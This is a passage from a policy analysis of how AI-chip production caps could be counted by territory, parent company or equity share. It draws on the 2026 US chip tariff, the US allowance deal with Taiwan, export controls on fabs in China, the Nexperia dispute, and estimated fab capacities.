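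However, almost all of Taiwan's power concerns whether a fab may open and which processes it may run. An output cap requires somebody who can control how much the fab makes each year, and Taiwan has no procedure for ordering the Phoenix fab to start fewer wafers next quarter. It could threaten to order TSMC out of Arizona, but nobody would believe that threat over a few thousand extra wafers, and the American government could keep the machines where they are. Washington can send inspectors to the fab and fine its operator under American law. The secretariat's test therefore favours the host state on quantity.

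The argument from control would also give other countries a claim. The Netherlands decides where ASML's most advanced machines may be exported. If the power to withhold technology made a government answerable for the chips, the Netherlands would be answerable for a large part of the world's AI accelerators, including those made in Taiwan.

Taiwan's control may be weaker than the N-2 rule suggests. Ministers have variously described the gap as law, as an old rule and as a condition for China alone. The United States also hosts the Arizona fabs and is the country Taiwan most relies on for its defence, so Taiwan would find it hard to refuse an expansion in the United States merely because its own allowance was running out. Under the parent rule, it might have to choose between breaking the treaty and angering the United States.

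Defenders of the parent rule could argue that Taiwan would develop the necessary controls once it had to account for the chips. This is possible, since the Kuomintang's bill already outlines a quantity limit. But the rule would then require asking a foreign government to ration production at a plant on American soil, which Congress would be unlikely to ratify.

The centrifuge treaties suggest a better use for Taiwan's power. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany decided whether Urenco's machines could go to New Mexico, while the United States accounts for the uranium there. A chip treaty could likewise recognise Taiwan's right to decide which processes leave the island, but count wafers made abroad toward the host's allowance. Taiwan would probably want something in return, such as a larger allowance for its own territory, and its ability to withhold the next node would give it strong leverage.

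## US tariff allowances for Taiwanese firms that build in America

Taiwan can withhold its next manufacturing process, and the United States can make it expensive for companies without American fabs to sell chips in the country. In January 2026, the US government promised an allowance against future chip tariffs to Taiwanese companies only. Its size depends on how much capacity they build in the US.

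### The 25% tariff of January 2026

On 14 January President Trump signed a proclamation under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips from the next day.

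The duty covers very few chips. It depends partly on a chip's score, which is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 16,000. The duty applies to scores between 14,000 and 17,500, or between 20,800 and 21,100, if the chip's memory speed also falls within a set range. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, according to Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026). Chips that score above both ranges are exempt, even though the tariff is meant to bring advanced manufacturing back to the US.

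A likely explanation is trade with China. On 15 January the Commerce Department also began reviewing applications to export these chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. An importer who brings H200s into the United States and sends them on to China owes the 25% tariff and gets no refund.

Most other buyers are exempt. The duty does not apply to chips for American data centres, which the proclamation defines as sites needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. It also does not apply to chips for repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry or the public sector. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that importers paid almost no duty on the $143.2 billion of processing units they brought into the country in the first half of 2026.

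These exemptions depend on how and where the buyer will use the chip. The fab's location and owner don't affect them, so the January tariff follows neither the territory rule nor the parent rule.

The proclamation also described a second phase, in which the president might put a "significant" tariff on a much wider range of chips after trade talks ended. Companies that invested in American chip production could earn relief from that tariff.

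### The agreement with Taiwan

Taiwan negotiated its tariff relief in advance. On 15 January the two offices that serve as unofficial embassies between Washington and Taipei signed a memorandum on investment. The US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* lists the main terms. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. The United States would cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%.

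The allowance applies to future section 232 duties on Taiwanese chips. While a Taiwanese company is building new capacity in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of those duties. Once the project is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. The company would pay a reduced rate on imports above the allowance. Taiwan's cabinet puts that rate at 15% at most, with no other duty added, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

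The day after the signing, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said Taiwanese companies that did not invest in the United States might face tariffs of up to 100%, Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick Says Some Korean, Taiwanese Firms Risk 100% Chip Tariffs* (2026) reports. He gave South Korean memory makers the same warning.

### A fab for 20,000 wafers a month

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells American customers Taiwanese-made chips from 60,000 wafers a month, then decides to build a US fab for 20,000 wafers a month. During construction, it may import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips tariff-free (2.5 × 20,000). When the fab is complete, the allowance falls to 30,000 (1.5 × 20,000).

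The table assumes that each wafer's chips are worth $20,000 at the border. It applies the threatened 100% rate to imports by a company with no American project, and 15% to imports above the allowance by a company with one. All wafer figures are monthly.

| | No US project | During construction | Just opened, at a quarter of capacity | At full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers made in the US | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
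| Wafers imported | 60,000 | 60,000 | 55,000 | 40,000 |
| Duty-free allowance | 0 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Imports that pay duty | 60,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Monthly duty | $1.2 billion | $30 million | $75 million | $30 million |

At full output, the company's allowance is 20,000 wafers smaller, but it makes 20,000 wafers in America, which owe no import duty. It can therefore still sell 50,000 wafers in the United States free of the tariff. This holds for a fab of any size because the two multiples differ by exactly one.

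The allowance starts with construction, so the company gets most of the benefit before the fab makes anything. It is worst off just after the fab opens, when the allowance has fallen and the fab is still far from full output. This gives the company a reason to delay declaring the project complete. However, the higher multiple applies only during an "approved" construction period, so American officials would presumably set the end date.

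If the firm started a second fab of the same size on the day the first one opened, and both multiples applied at once, its allowance would be 80,000 wafers (30,000 + 50,000). TSMC has Arizona fabs at several stages, so it would gain a great deal if the multiples could be combined this way. But the published terms cover only "new" capacity, and it is unclear whether that includes the Phoenix fab that opened in 2024.

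Packaging creates another uncertainty, because chips from the 20,000 American wafers would come back as imports if they were packaged in Taiwan. Going by the May 2025 ruling on AMD's processors, customs would probably still treat them as American products. If they nevertheless counted toward the allowance, the company would have 60,000 wafers' worth of imports and an allowance of 30,000, and at full output it would owe $90 million a month in duty.

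The Commerce Department's summary gives no unit for capacity either. If officials count wafers regardless of node, a company could build a cheap fab for 28nm chips in Texas and use the resulting allowance to import 2nm chips from Taiwan. Weighting wafers by computing power would prevent that. Thompson Hine's *United States and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade & Investment* reports that the governments did not release the agreement's text when they signed it. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026) reports that Cheng Li-chiun, Taiwan's vice premier and chief trade negotiator, said in May that her government would help businesses negotiate individual quotas and the items they cover. The unit may therefore vary by company.

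### One fab in two counts

The allowance combines the two ways of counting. Officials need something like the parent rule to decide who qualifies, since TSMC's Arizona subsidiary is itself an American company. They need the territory rule to set the size of the allowance, because only capacity in the United States counts toward it. A TSMC fab in Phoenix therefore adds to both American production and the company's import rights. Samsung's fab in Taylor would not add to any allowance under this agreement, even if it made the same number of wafers, because Samsung is South Korean.

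Some projects would be hard to classify. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, has developed a 12nm process with Intel, and the two companies expect to begin mass production in 2027 at Intel's plants in Arizona. UMC would sell chips made in the United States, but Intel owns the plants. An allowance for companies "building" capacity might exclude UMC, while one for companies supplying chips from American plants would include it.

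It is also unclear who would use the allowance. Taiwanese chipmakers told 聯合新聞網 that they mostly ship to assembly plants, and that customers further down the supply chain usually have to work out the tariff on the finished product. If a server company imports a machine containing TSMC's chips, the server company owes any duty, so TSMC's allowance would help only if TSMC could pass the benefit on to that company.

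A fab can appear in both counts without causing a problem, because a tariff doesn't limit how many chips anyone makes or imports. The same formula would undermine an output cap, because each wafer of new capacity in Arizona would raise TSMC's limit in Taiwan by 1.5 wafers.

### What 40% refers to

Lutnick has wanted a large share of Taiwan's chipmaking since before the agreement. In September 2025 he proposed that the United States and Taiwan split production "50-50", which Taiwan rejected. In January 2026 he said his goal was to bring 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production to the United States, and that if this didn't happen, tariffs on Taiwan would probably rise to 100%. A few weeks later he described the goal as a 40% share of leading-edge chip manufacturing by the time the administration leaves office, according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to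 move 40 per cent* (2026).

Cheng responded in a television interview on 8 February that she had told the Americans "very clearly" that moving 40% of Taiwan's capacity was impossible, because the industry depends on a network of suppliers and skills that took decades to build. SpaceDaily reports that she compared the industry to an iceberg, with an enormous foundation under the water. She said Taiwan could expand in the United States, but its capacity at home would keep growing too.

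These figures use different counting rules. Lutnick's January goal uses the parent rule to identify Taiwan's companies and then the location of their plants, because Taiwan's production can take place in America only if "Taiwan's" refers to the companies. The February goal uses only territory, so Intel's American fabs and Samsung's in Taylor would help to meet it. Cheng's promise was also about territory, since it concerned capacity on the island.

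Her objection is strong against moving existing fabs, but Taiwanese companies could reach 40% without moving any. Suppose they have 100 units of capacity in Taiwan and none in the United States:

| | Capacity in Taiwan | Capacity in the US | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 40 units | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Keep everything in Taiwan and build abroad | 100 | 67 | 40% |
| Expand in Taiwan by half and build abroad | 150 | 100 | 40% |

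In the last two cases, Lutnick would reach his 40% goal and Cheng could still say that nothing had left Taiwan. But 40% looks out of reach under either version of the goal before the administration's term ends in January 2029, because too much would have to be built. Early in 2026, Taiwan's economy ministry expected the United States to have only about 15% of production below 5nm in 2030. TSMC has since promised more American fabs, but they take years to build.

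The multiples in the agreement also produce a 40% share. Once the example fab is running at full output, the company can sell 50,000 wafers' worth of chips in the United States free of the tariff, and it makes 20,000 of those wafers there. The match with the other 40% target may be a coincidence. This one is much easier to meet because it covers only chips for American customers, not Taiwan's sales to the rest of the world.

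US government estimates of domestic chipmaking have the same problem. The US Department of Commerce puts the American share of world wafer fabrication at 37% in 1990 and under 10% in 2024. According to the January proclamation, the country "fully manufactures" about 10% of the chips it needs. That would be about 2.5% of world demand, since the country consumes about a quarter of the world's chips. The word "fully" probably explains much of the gap, because a wafer made in Phoenix and packaged in Taiwan counts as American fabrication but not as a fully American chip. Some of the gap probably also comes from chips that American fabs sell abroad.

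In September 2026 Lutnick told the broadcaster CNBC, "Taiwan will bring 40% of their chip production to America." Chen and Chi report in *Lutnick* that Taiwanese trade officials had not responded to their questions about this by the time of broadcast. The Commerce Department's January list of terms contains no such commitment. Kung, Taiwan's economy minister, had just announced another $20 billion of investment in the United States, but he attributed it mainly to strong demand and said Taiwan would remain the main production base.

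### What Washington had published by December 2026

The proclamation gave Lutnick until 1 July to update President Trump on the market for data-centre chips, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, found that no update had been published by late August, and none is known to have been published since. Lutnick may have delivered it privately, since the proclamation did not require a public report.

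The review matters because the data-centre exemption covers so much trade. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in June that removing the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The estimate is probably high, because the association's members would pay much of the duty.

The wider tariff has not appeared either. In his September interview, Lutnick promised a "targeted, thoughtful" policy under which "if you build here you don't pay". Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes a broad tariff that would exempt companies committed to American manufacturing. Taken literally, this exemption is more generous than the January agreement, because a company that builds in the United States would pay no tariff on any of its imports and would not need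 a quota.

Taiwan has been asking for a firmer assurance, and in May Cheng said she wanted Washington to confirm the allowances before imposing the tariff. The same day, the United States carried out other parts of the memorandum, lowering duties on Taiwanese car parts, wood products and aircraft components. The notice of these cuts did not mention chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. formalizes tariff concessions for Taiwan under investment MOU* (2026).

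On 25 November the Trump administration proposed separate tariffs under section 301 on 14 economies, including Taiwan. The proposal exempts chips and servers from every economy on the list except China, as Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't* explains. A day later Taiwan's government said Washington had still not announced the wider section 232 tariff on chips, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*.

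The tariff that the 2.5 and 1.5 multiples would reduce does not yet exist, so no company can have saved any duty through them. The threat of the tariff may still be influencing investment. The US Department of Commerce credits the January agreement for TSMC's latest expansion in Arizona, though demand for AI chips would have given TSMC a reason to build anyway. Taiwanese companies are committing money to American fabs without knowing how large an import allowance they will get for each one.

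## Rules that look at the owner: foreign fabs in China, and Nexperia

The American tariff offer rewards Taiwanese companies for owning fabs in the United States. American export controls also depend on who owns a fab, but they apply to fabs in China. A Chinese-owned plant and a Korean-owned plant there can face different rules even if they make the same kind of chip.

The controls, introduced in October 2022, require a licence to send American chipmaking tools to a fab in China that makes logic chips at 16nm or below, DRAM at 18nm or below, or NAND with at least 128 layers. NAND stores data in phones and solid-state drives, and a chip with more layers holds more. If a Chinese company owned the fab, officials applied a presumption of denial, which made refusal nearly automatic. If the owner came from the United States or an allied country, they decided case by case.

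Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese company, makes NAND in Wuhan, and Samsung makes it in Xi'an. Customs would classify the chips from both cities as Chinese, but in 2022 only Samsung had much chance of getting new American machines. American regulators used ownership to predict who would benefit from the machines, not to count anyone's output.

### A standing permission, then yearly licences

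The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver almost at once, so they did not have to wait for case-by-case decisions. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025), BIS worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, then extended the waiver in 2023 by updating the two companies' entries on its list of "validated end users". Suppliers can ship approved items to a validated end user's named plants without applying for a licence each time. TSMC, which has a fab in Nanjing, had the same status.

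In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the permission from the Korean-owned plants on 31 December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimates that this would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year, at about half an hour each, not counting the wait for an answer. The Straits Times' *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reports that TSMC's permission ended on the same day and that the two Korean companies received licences covering 2026.

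| Period | Chinese-owned advanced fab | Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2022 | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review, with a waiver |
| From October 2023 | Presumption of denial | Standing permission for approved items |
| 2026 | Presumption of denial | Yearly licence; officials say they will not license upgrades or expansion |

BIS therefore gives more weight to a fab's location, and less to its owner's nationality, than it used to. A Korean-owned fab in China can still get the American machines it needs to keep operating, but BIS no longer assumes that expansion there is acceptable because the owner is Korean.

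### What counts as expansion

The companies are still upgrading their Chinese plants. Samsung is converting lines in Xi'an from chips with about 200 layers to chips with 286, and aims to make 40,000 wafers of the new chips a month by December 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* (2026). Samsung confirmed the upgrade and said it was complying with US rules and not adding capacity. Reuters, which reported the story, could not establish how far Washington had licensed the equipment.

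Samsung may be right if the measure is wafers. But if storage rises in proportion to layers, 40,000 wafers with 286 layers hold as much data as 57,200 of the older ones. An AI chip cap that counted wafers without weighting them would also fail to limit increases in capacity per wafer.

SK Hynix's dispute is over a cleanroom it built in Dalian in 2023 and has not yet filled. The company argues that installing tools there would not add capacity because the room already exists, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). That is hard to accept, because Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories* reports that the second Dalian factory would make 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month and raise the site's capacity by half. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had neither granted nor formally refused a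 licence to install the tools, and the two sides were still negotiating a separate one for maintenance in 2027.

Washington has a reason to hesitate, since SK Hynix wants to use the profits from Dalian to help pay for two fabs in New York State that would cost about $45 billion. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the controls risk burdening the companies whose investment the United States is trying to attract.

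The Dalian fab is also hard to classify by its owner's nationality. It is in China and makes chips for Solidigm, a company based in California and owned by SK Hynix of South Korea. Intel owned the fab until SK Hynix bought the business. BIS still listed it as "Intel Semiconductor (Dalian)" when it removed the fab from the American list of approved plants, months after the sale was complete. A treaty that counted fabs by owner would need a faster way of recording sales.

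### When a buyer outside China counts as Chinese

The controls on AI chips themselves depend on who is buying. Since October 2023, a company anywhere in the world has needed a licence to receive advanced AI chips if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Chinese company's German subsidiary would therefore need a licence to buy accelerators for a data centre in Frankfurt, while a German-owned company would not. A rule that classified fabs by parent nationality would also have to trace ownership past the subsidiary to the ultimate parent.

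Location still matters. Exports to about 40 countries already required a licence for every buyer, and a rule of November 2026 added five more countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The same rule extends the headquarters test to companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to chips with a combined performance score above 12 million. On the scale used for the January tariff, 750 chips scoring 16,000 each would reach that threshold. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if a data centre later takes on such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

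A foundry also needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the chip's designer or the designer qualifies based on where it is headquartered. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or one of a list of friendly countries can qualify, but those headquartered in Israel cannot, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

BIS adopted an earlier version of the designer test because foundries could not reliably tell what they were making. It found that designers could misstate a chip's performance and that contracts might forbid a foundry to examine the design file (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS preferred to rely on verifiable facts, such as the node, which the foundry always knows. This is a good argument for capping wafers by node rather than by the customer's stated use for the chip.

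### The 50% rule

A headquarters test requires someone to decide where a company is really run. In September 2025 BIS adopted a more mechanical test for a different set of controls, the Entity List, which names companies that suppliers may not sell controlled American goods to without a licence. Previously, the restrictions did not cover a listed company's subsidiary if it was a separate legal company, unless the list named it too. The new Affiliates Rule, or 50% rule, extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies hold at least half the shares.

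National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds listed companies' stakes together, so holdings of 30% and 20% reach the threshold. Coverage also passes down a chain of ownership. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, which runs a fab. The rule covers both A and B, although the listed company's economic share of the fab is only 25%. If the listed company sells 1% of A, the rule no longer covers either company, whereas an equity rule would only reduce the share of the fab attributed to the listed company from 25% to 24.5%.

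The test measures ownership, not control, so a listed company can hold 49% of the shares and most of the board seats and still fall below the threshold. Apollo's 49% stake in Intel's Irish fab would have fallen just short. A threshold like this would be easy to apply in a production treaty, but companies could easily evade it.

The rule was in force for a few weeks. In November 2025 the United States suspended it for a year, and in return China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. Shortly before the year ended, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The text remains in the regulations, and whether the rule takes effect again probably depends on the trade truce.

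### Nexperia and the Dutch order

Governments have disagreed about who should run the plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker that began as part of Philips. The company makes simple chips in huge numbers for cars, phones and other products. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines for packaging.

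A territory rule would count those wafers as German and British, and a parent rule as Chinese. Neither rule would count any of them as Dutch, yet it was the Dutch government that intervened.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act to issue an order to the whole Nexperia group. According to a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), he did so because he believed that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controlled Wingtech, was moving equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company outside the group. Karremans also believed there were plans to close or shrink the European sites afterwards.

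The government's order on Nexperia let the minister block decisions that could harm the group's production capacity, expertise or continuity, and it required ordinary production and exports to continue at every plant. This was narrower than the seizure that newspapers widely reported. Like Taiwan's limits on technology sent abroad, the order controlled what could leave but not how much the fabs made.

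The larger change came from a court. On 1 October several of Nexperia's own directors complained to the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which hears disputes about how companies are run. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote, and put all but one of the shares under an independent administrator. Wingtech's side still owns those shares but can no longer vote them. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the minister's order played no role in the judges' later decision to keep these measures.

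American pressure may also have mattered. Wingtech had been on the Entity List since December 2024, and the 50% rule, adopted just as the Dutch acted, extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The Dutch government denied acting under pressure from Washington, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). But the court found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy because of the threat of sanctions, so the listing probably helped start the conflict even if Washington did not ask for the Dutch order.

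### China stops the packaged chips

On 4 October China began requiring permits to export finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites, though wafers from Europe could still go in. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda had to halt production of some models, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

The United States and China announced on 1 November that exports would resume, and China began granting exemptions. On 19 November Karremans suspended the Dutch order, though Nexperia must still tell the ministry if it moves equipment or know-how between its sites. The court's measures stayed in place.

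By then the company had split. Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese packaging plant, saying the plant had not paid for them. The Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from the Netherlands, and Nexperia accuses them of opening unauthorised bank accounts. In March 2026 the subsidiaries announced they were making chips on their own, using 12-inch wafers, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026).

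Courts in both countries have since made orders that pull in opposite directions:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Amsterdam | Orders an investigation of Nexperia's management; Zhang stays suspended |
| August 2026 | Dongguan | Freezes Nexperia's and its equipment unit's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029 |
| November 2026 | Amsterdam | Tells Wingtech to withdraw claims it filed in China, with penalties of up to €300 million |

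In the Dongguan case, Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) under a Chinese law against foreign sanctions. The case has not gone to trial, and the freeze blocks any sale of the Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech in the Netherlands, alleging among other things that Wingtech built a separate supply chain in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech denies the claims.

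Wingtech also rejects the latest Amsterdam ruling and plans to appeal. It says the ruling has no legal effect in China and warns that anyone who helps to breach the Chinese court's orders may be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). In late 2026, the managers whom the Dutch court supports run the European and South-East Asian plants, while the Chinese plants operate separately. The dispute has reduced Wingtech's revenue, which fell by 93% in the first nine months of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

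### Who could make a fab keep to a quota

China's export controls worked because Nexperia's packaging plants were in China, though China is often described as having used its power as the home of Nexperia's parent, Wingtech. Beijing could have imposed the same controls on a Dutch-owned packaging plant there. If Nexperia had packaged everything in Malaysia, Wingtech's nationality alone would have given China much less to bargain with.

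Ownership gave the Netherlands just as little power in China. On paper, Nexperia owns all or nearly all of the Chinese subsidiaries that ignore it. The Dutch court could change who ran the fabs in Germany and Britain, where the managers accepted its authority, but it could not change who ran the plant in Dongguan.

Suppose a treaty limits Nexperia's German fab to 20,000 wafers a month, and inspectors find it making 21,000. Germany could fine the operator or have some of the machines sealed until output fell back to the limit. It would not need help from Wingtech or Beijing. A host state can even bar a company from owning a fab, as Britain did on national security grounds with Nexperia and a wafer fab in Newport, Wales.

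If the treaty used the parent rule, China would be responsible for the extra wafers. It could tell Wingtech to cut production, but Wingtech has had no effective vote at Nexperia since October 2025. It could stop the Chinese plants from packaging Nexperia's chips, but that would delay the permitted wafers as well as the extra ones. Nexperia could then send more of its wafers to Malaysia and the Philippines, where packaging continued normally throughout the 2025 stoppage. China could hurt the company badly without getting the fab's output back to 20,000.

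In calmer times, a home state could have more control over plants abroad, because parent companies normally control their subsidiaries. Taiwan could pass a law fining TSMC for each wafer its Phoenix plant made over a set limit, and TSMC would probably obey. But this works only while the host state tolerates it. If the US government wanted the extra wafers, an American court could put the Arizona subsidiary under new management, much as the Amsterdam court did with Nexperia.

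Cutting off tools is too slow to enforce a monthly or yearly number. Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) notes that the two companies may keep using the machines they already have in China, whatever BIS decides about new ones. Refusing tools does not necessarily stop growth either. After almost four years of near-automatic refusals, YMTC had 38.5% of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, partly because the controls also held back its Korean competitors.

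A supplier state can, however, set numerical limits in a licence. Under an American rule of January 2026, a company exporting chips like Nvidia's H200 to China may ship at most half as many of a given product there as it ships to American customers. It must also show that the exports will not take foundry capacity away from American buyers, according to the Federal Register. A yearly licence for tools or spare parts could likewise require a fab to stay under its wafer quota. Somebody would still have to count the wafers, and inspectors can enter the fab only with the host state's permission.

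Relying on the host state's power also has a weakness, because the host may itself want to break the quota. It could take over a foreign-owned fab and run it at full capacity. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries kept operating after the break with Europe and had their own chips within about five months, but the chips were simple and other companies in China could supply the wafers. A seized 3nm fab would still depend on TSMC's engineers and ASML's parts. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore make cheating very damaging for a host, even though neither could run the quota from abroad.

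## A capped output counted under each rule

Germany could cap Nexperia's fab at 20,000 wafers a month, but a treaty would still have to count those wafers toward some country's total. The choice of country matters more when more advanced fabs are outside their owners' home countries. There are few such fabs at the end of 2026, but foreign-owned capacity should be roughly four times as large by about 2028.

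Suppose a cap covers every wafer made on a 5nm-class or newer process. It would include the 4nm wafers from Phoenix and Intel's output at Leixlip, but not wafers from Dresden or the first Kumamoto fab. Inspectors count the wafers in the fab, so packages with dies from several countries don't complicate the count.

### Capacity, fab by fab

Chipmakers rarely publish the capacity of individual fabs. TSMC promises only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month from Arizona. Most other figures come from unnamed suppliers through the Asian press, and they vary. PurePC's *TSMC osiągnie miesięcznie 140 000 wafli w litografii 2 nm* put TSMC's 2nm capacity at 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Later estimates are lower, at 100,000 (김, *TSMC, 올해 4분기 3나노 생산량 18만장 예상…엔비디아 등 주문 수요 영향*) and 90,000 (정, 2026, *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*). The table below uses 90,000 because it is the most recent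 estimate and reportedly comes from plans TSMC had just shared with its suppliers. Both later accounts give 180,000 for 3nm. All of this capacity is in Taiwan. The figure of 100,000 for TSMC's 5nm and 4nm lines there is a round illustrative number.

The first Arizona fab makes between 10,000 and 30,000 wafers a month, according to Industrial Info's *TSMC's Phoenix Fab 21 Expansion Strengthens U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing*. TSMC usually builds fabs in modules of about 20,000, as TrendForce's *Intel Fab 52 Reportedly Rivals TSMC Arizona Phase 1 and 2 Combined* (2025) notes, so 20,000 is a reasonable guess for each Arizona fab.

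The data on Samsung's capacity are poor. PurePC puts its 2nm capacity at 21,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but the same article seems to overstate TSMC's capacity. The table rounds Samsung's figure to 20,000 and adds an illustrative 40,000 for its 4nm and 3nm lines in South Korea. Samsung's Taylor plant is only at the trial stage but could make up to 50,000 wafers a month, according to CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026).

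Intel was making about 30,000 wafers a month in Arizona and Oregon in July on 18A, its rough equivalent of 2nm, according to TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly*. Both figures for Leixlip are illustrative. The second is higher because Dina (2026), in *Intel commits $5.7bn to Xeon production in Ireland*, reports that most of Intel's €5 billion for the site is due by 2027.

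| Plants (thousand wafers a month) | End of 2026 | About 2028 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | 370 | 420 | Press estimates for 2nm and 3nm; illustrative for 5nm and 4nm |
| TSMC, Arizona | 20 | 60 | Estimate of 20 per fab |
| TSMC, second Kumamoto fab | 0 | 20 | Illustrative: one standard module |
| Samsung, South Korea | 60 | 60 | Weak estimate for 2nm; the rest illustrative |
| Samsung, Taylor | 0 | 50 | Press estimate of the maximum |
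| Intel, United States | 30 | 60 | Estimates, plus an illustrative 20 in 2028 |
| Intel, Leixlip | 20 | 30 | Illustrative |
| Total | 500 | 700 | |

The 2028 column counts fabs due to open by the end of that year at full output, although Kumamoto should start only in December. 김's sources expect TSMC to reach 220,000 to 250,000 wafers a month at 3nm in Taiwan, Arizona and Kumamoto together, and 180,000 at 2nm. The table uses 240,000 for 3nm and 180,000 for 2nm, and places 20,000 of the 2nm wafers in the third Arizona fab. It also reduces the older Taiwanese lines to an illustrative 60,000, because TSMC is converting 5nm equipment to 3nm. For Intel, the table uses the 40,000 that TrendForce reports for Fab 52 at full output, plus 20,000 for Oregon and the unfinished Fab 62.

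The table leaves out China's SMIC and Japan's Rapidus. Adding them would lower everyone else's share without affecting the comparison, since both companies make their wafers in their home countries.

### Three sums over the same plants

Let *q* be the number of wafers a plant makes in a month. A country's total is then:

- under the territory rule, the sum of *q* over all plants on its territory;
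- under the parent rule, the sum of *q* over all plants whose ultimate parent company has its nationality;
- under the equity rule, the sum of *s* × *q* over all plants anywhere, where *s* is the fraction of each plant that the country's companies own.

The equity rule is the equity-share method that companies use to count their emissions. Each plant has one host and one ultimate parent, and the owners' fractions add up to one, so the three rules always give the same world total and differ only in how they divide it.

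The parent and equity rules give the same answers for the end of 2026 if each plant has a single owner. That assumption simplifies Intel's case, because Intel set up its new Arizona fabs in 2022 as a joint venture in which the Canadian investment firm Brookfield took 49%. The estimate of 30,000 wafers does not separate Arizona from Oregon, so the tables treat all of Intel's fabs as wholly American-owned.

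| End of 2026 (thousand wafers a month) | Territory rule | Parent and equity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 370 (74%) | 390 (78%) |
| South Korea | 60 (12%) | 60 (12%) |
| United States | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Ireland | 20 (4%) | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

The choice of rule hardly matters yet. It changes which country is credited with 40,000 wafers, or 8% of the total. The American figure stays the same because, under the parent rule, the United States loses 20,000 wafers from Phoenix and gains 20,000 from Leixlip. Those amounts match only because of rounding. If Leixlip made only 10,000, the United States would have 50,000 wafers by territory and 40,000 by parent.

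By 2028 the accounts differ much more:

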